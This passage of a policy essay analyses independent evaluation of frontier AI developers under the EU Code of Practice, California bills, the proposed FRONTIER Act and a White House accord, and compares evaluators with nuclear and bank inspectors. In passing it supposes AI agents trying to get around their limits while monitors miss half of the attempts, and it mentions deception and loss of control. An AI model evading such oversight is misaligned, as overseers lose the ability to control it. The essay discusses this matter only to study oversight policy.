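Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to appoint qualified independent evaluators for models that pose systemic risk, and to report the results to the AI Office. The developer chooses the evaluators and makes the first decision about how to respond to their findings. It can skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty. The shortage of evaluators can therefore excuse a developer from using one, so training more evaluators would make the Code stricter in practice.

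California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. Another California bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state license private bodies to certify models. Certification would have been voluntary, but a certified developer would have gained a defence in injury lawsuits. This would have given developers a strong reason to give outsiders access, but also a reason to look for the certifier with the lowest standards. AB 1405, introduced the same year, would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency that also took complaints about misconduct, but would not have required developers to hire an auditor.

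Illinois passed a frontier safety measure, SB 315, in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the main federal proposal followed soon after.

### The FRONTIER Act

That proposal became several bills. The most important for outside scrutiny is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Trahan's office, describes duties that increase with the developer's size.

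Any company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on it and tell the government about critical safety incidents. Developers with gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development in three years would also need an annual independent audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, would have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), which could demand unredacted records at any time.

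A new Commerce Department official would license the IVOs. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Disobeying an order could cost the developer $10 million per violation per day. Of these measures, this one provides the most direct route from an outsider's finding to a decision.

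The threshold is high, though. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The Hugging Face attack would probably have counted as a reportable loss of control, but nothing known about it comes near those figures. If an IVO found that a developer's monitors missed half of its agents' attempts to get around their limits, but no disaster was yet foreseeable, the Secretary could not use the emergency power. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies close such gaps early.

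The standard an IVO would apply is also loose. It would judge whether a developer had reduced the danger enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model promised $100 billion in benefits and might cause $1 trillion in damage, an IVO that put the chance of disaster at 1% would expect a loss of $10 billion and approve the model, while one that put the chance at 20% would expect a loss of $200 billion and reject it. Both IVOs could be honest and competent, and the developer would get to choose between them.

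The bill is unlikely to pass in its original form. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Democrats then won both houses in the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to the changes. The new version would require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.

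Trahan's outline of 19 November would also let stricter state laws survive, though she had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The original bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and was aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reported that speakers at a Washington panel on 1 December doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

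In September 2026, the American developers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, a voluntary commitment to use independent external auditors. If a signatory published a false account of its audits, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat that as deceiving consumers, but the penalty would be for the false statement, not for any danger from the company's models.

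| Measure | Who gives access | To whom | What can follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | The AI Office or experts the Commission appoints | Required repairs, restriction or withdrawal; fines for disobeying |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign | Evaluators the developer appoints | The developer decides first and informs the AI Office |
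| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The largest developers | A licensed IVO the developer retains | Referral within 72 hours and a possible emergency order, if catastrophe is imminent |
| SB 813, as introduced | Developers that want certification | A licensed private body | No certificate, so no special defence in court |
| AB 1405, as introduced | Nobody has to | Enrolled auditors, if a developer hires one | Nothing specific |
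| White House accord | Companies that signed | External auditors | No legal consequence |

### Inspectors with legal powers

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Nuclear inspectors may be a closer match, because Altman and Anthropic promised evaluators access very similar to theirs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every operating plant, and its rules entitle them to immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees".

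The owner of a nuclear plant can't refuse, choose or remove the inspectors whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations there. The owner has to give them office space, and the plant's staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The Commission moves its inspectors to another site after several years so that they don't grow too close to the company. It can also order a reactor to shut down. If METR finds something alarming at Anthropic, it can tell the company's staff and the public, but it can't force anyone to act.

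METR does have one advantage over bank examiners in that it can publish its findings. Examiners' reports are normally confidential, so a bank's customers may never learn what the examiners thought of it.

Inspectors with legal powers don't always use them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's supervisors had 31 open findings against it, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. They had seen many of the bank's weaknesses but hadn't made it fix them in time. Evaluators without the power to force changes might at least have published the findings, although that could have started the panic sooner.

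Nuclear inspectors also have detailed technical standards to enforce, whereas an AI inspector with the power to shut down a training run would often have no agreed measurement to justify doing so. This is a stronger reason to develop standards through voluntary pilots now than to delay every legal power. Even before anyone agrees on how to measure deception, a law could guarantee access and protect employees who talk to inspectors.

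### Whether voluntary access delays regulation

Developers could use voluntary access to argue that laws are unnecessary. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, AI companies present outside evaluators as a way to develop the technology safely without slowing it down. A legislator who hears that METR already has desks at Anthropic may turn to another problem, and if Anthropic later ended the arrangement, no law would require it to restore access. Good terms at one company could also distract from poor ones elsewhere, since Google, Meta and xAI had announced nothing comparable by the end of November.

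The evidence so far is against a strong version of this objection, because American lawmakers didn't lose interest after the accord and the embedding agreements. The Democrats who won in November promised to investigate AI companies, and Lau and colleagues report that members of both parties formed a House AI safety caucus of more than two dozen. Trahan's rewritten bill would require more of developers than the original did. Outside auditing is also one of the few ideas that both large developers and safety advocates support, as Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena. This doesn't rule out delay, because the voluntary agreements were only weeks old and Congress might have moved even faster without them.

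False comfort is a more serious danger. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer has a serious hidden problem. An evaluator with limited access would find such a problem 40% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the evaluator reports finding nothing, the legislator's estimate should fall only to 13%. If the legislator assumes that the evaluator would have caught 95% of problems, the estimate will fall to about 1%. The report may be completely honest, but the legislator is misled by not knowing how much the evaluator could see. Assurance levels would help, as would a list of what the evaluator did not examine.

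The voluntary agreements can also make later laws better. Legislators can now ask METR and Apollo Research how much of employees' time an embedded evaluator takes and which redactions a developer demands, which nobody knew from experience before 2026. They could also take the best terms that any developer has accepted and require all its large competitors to offer the same. A developer that already gives this access would lose little under such a law and would no longer bear the burden alone. If it opposed the law, legislators should ask which part of the voluntary arrangement it wanted to be free to end.
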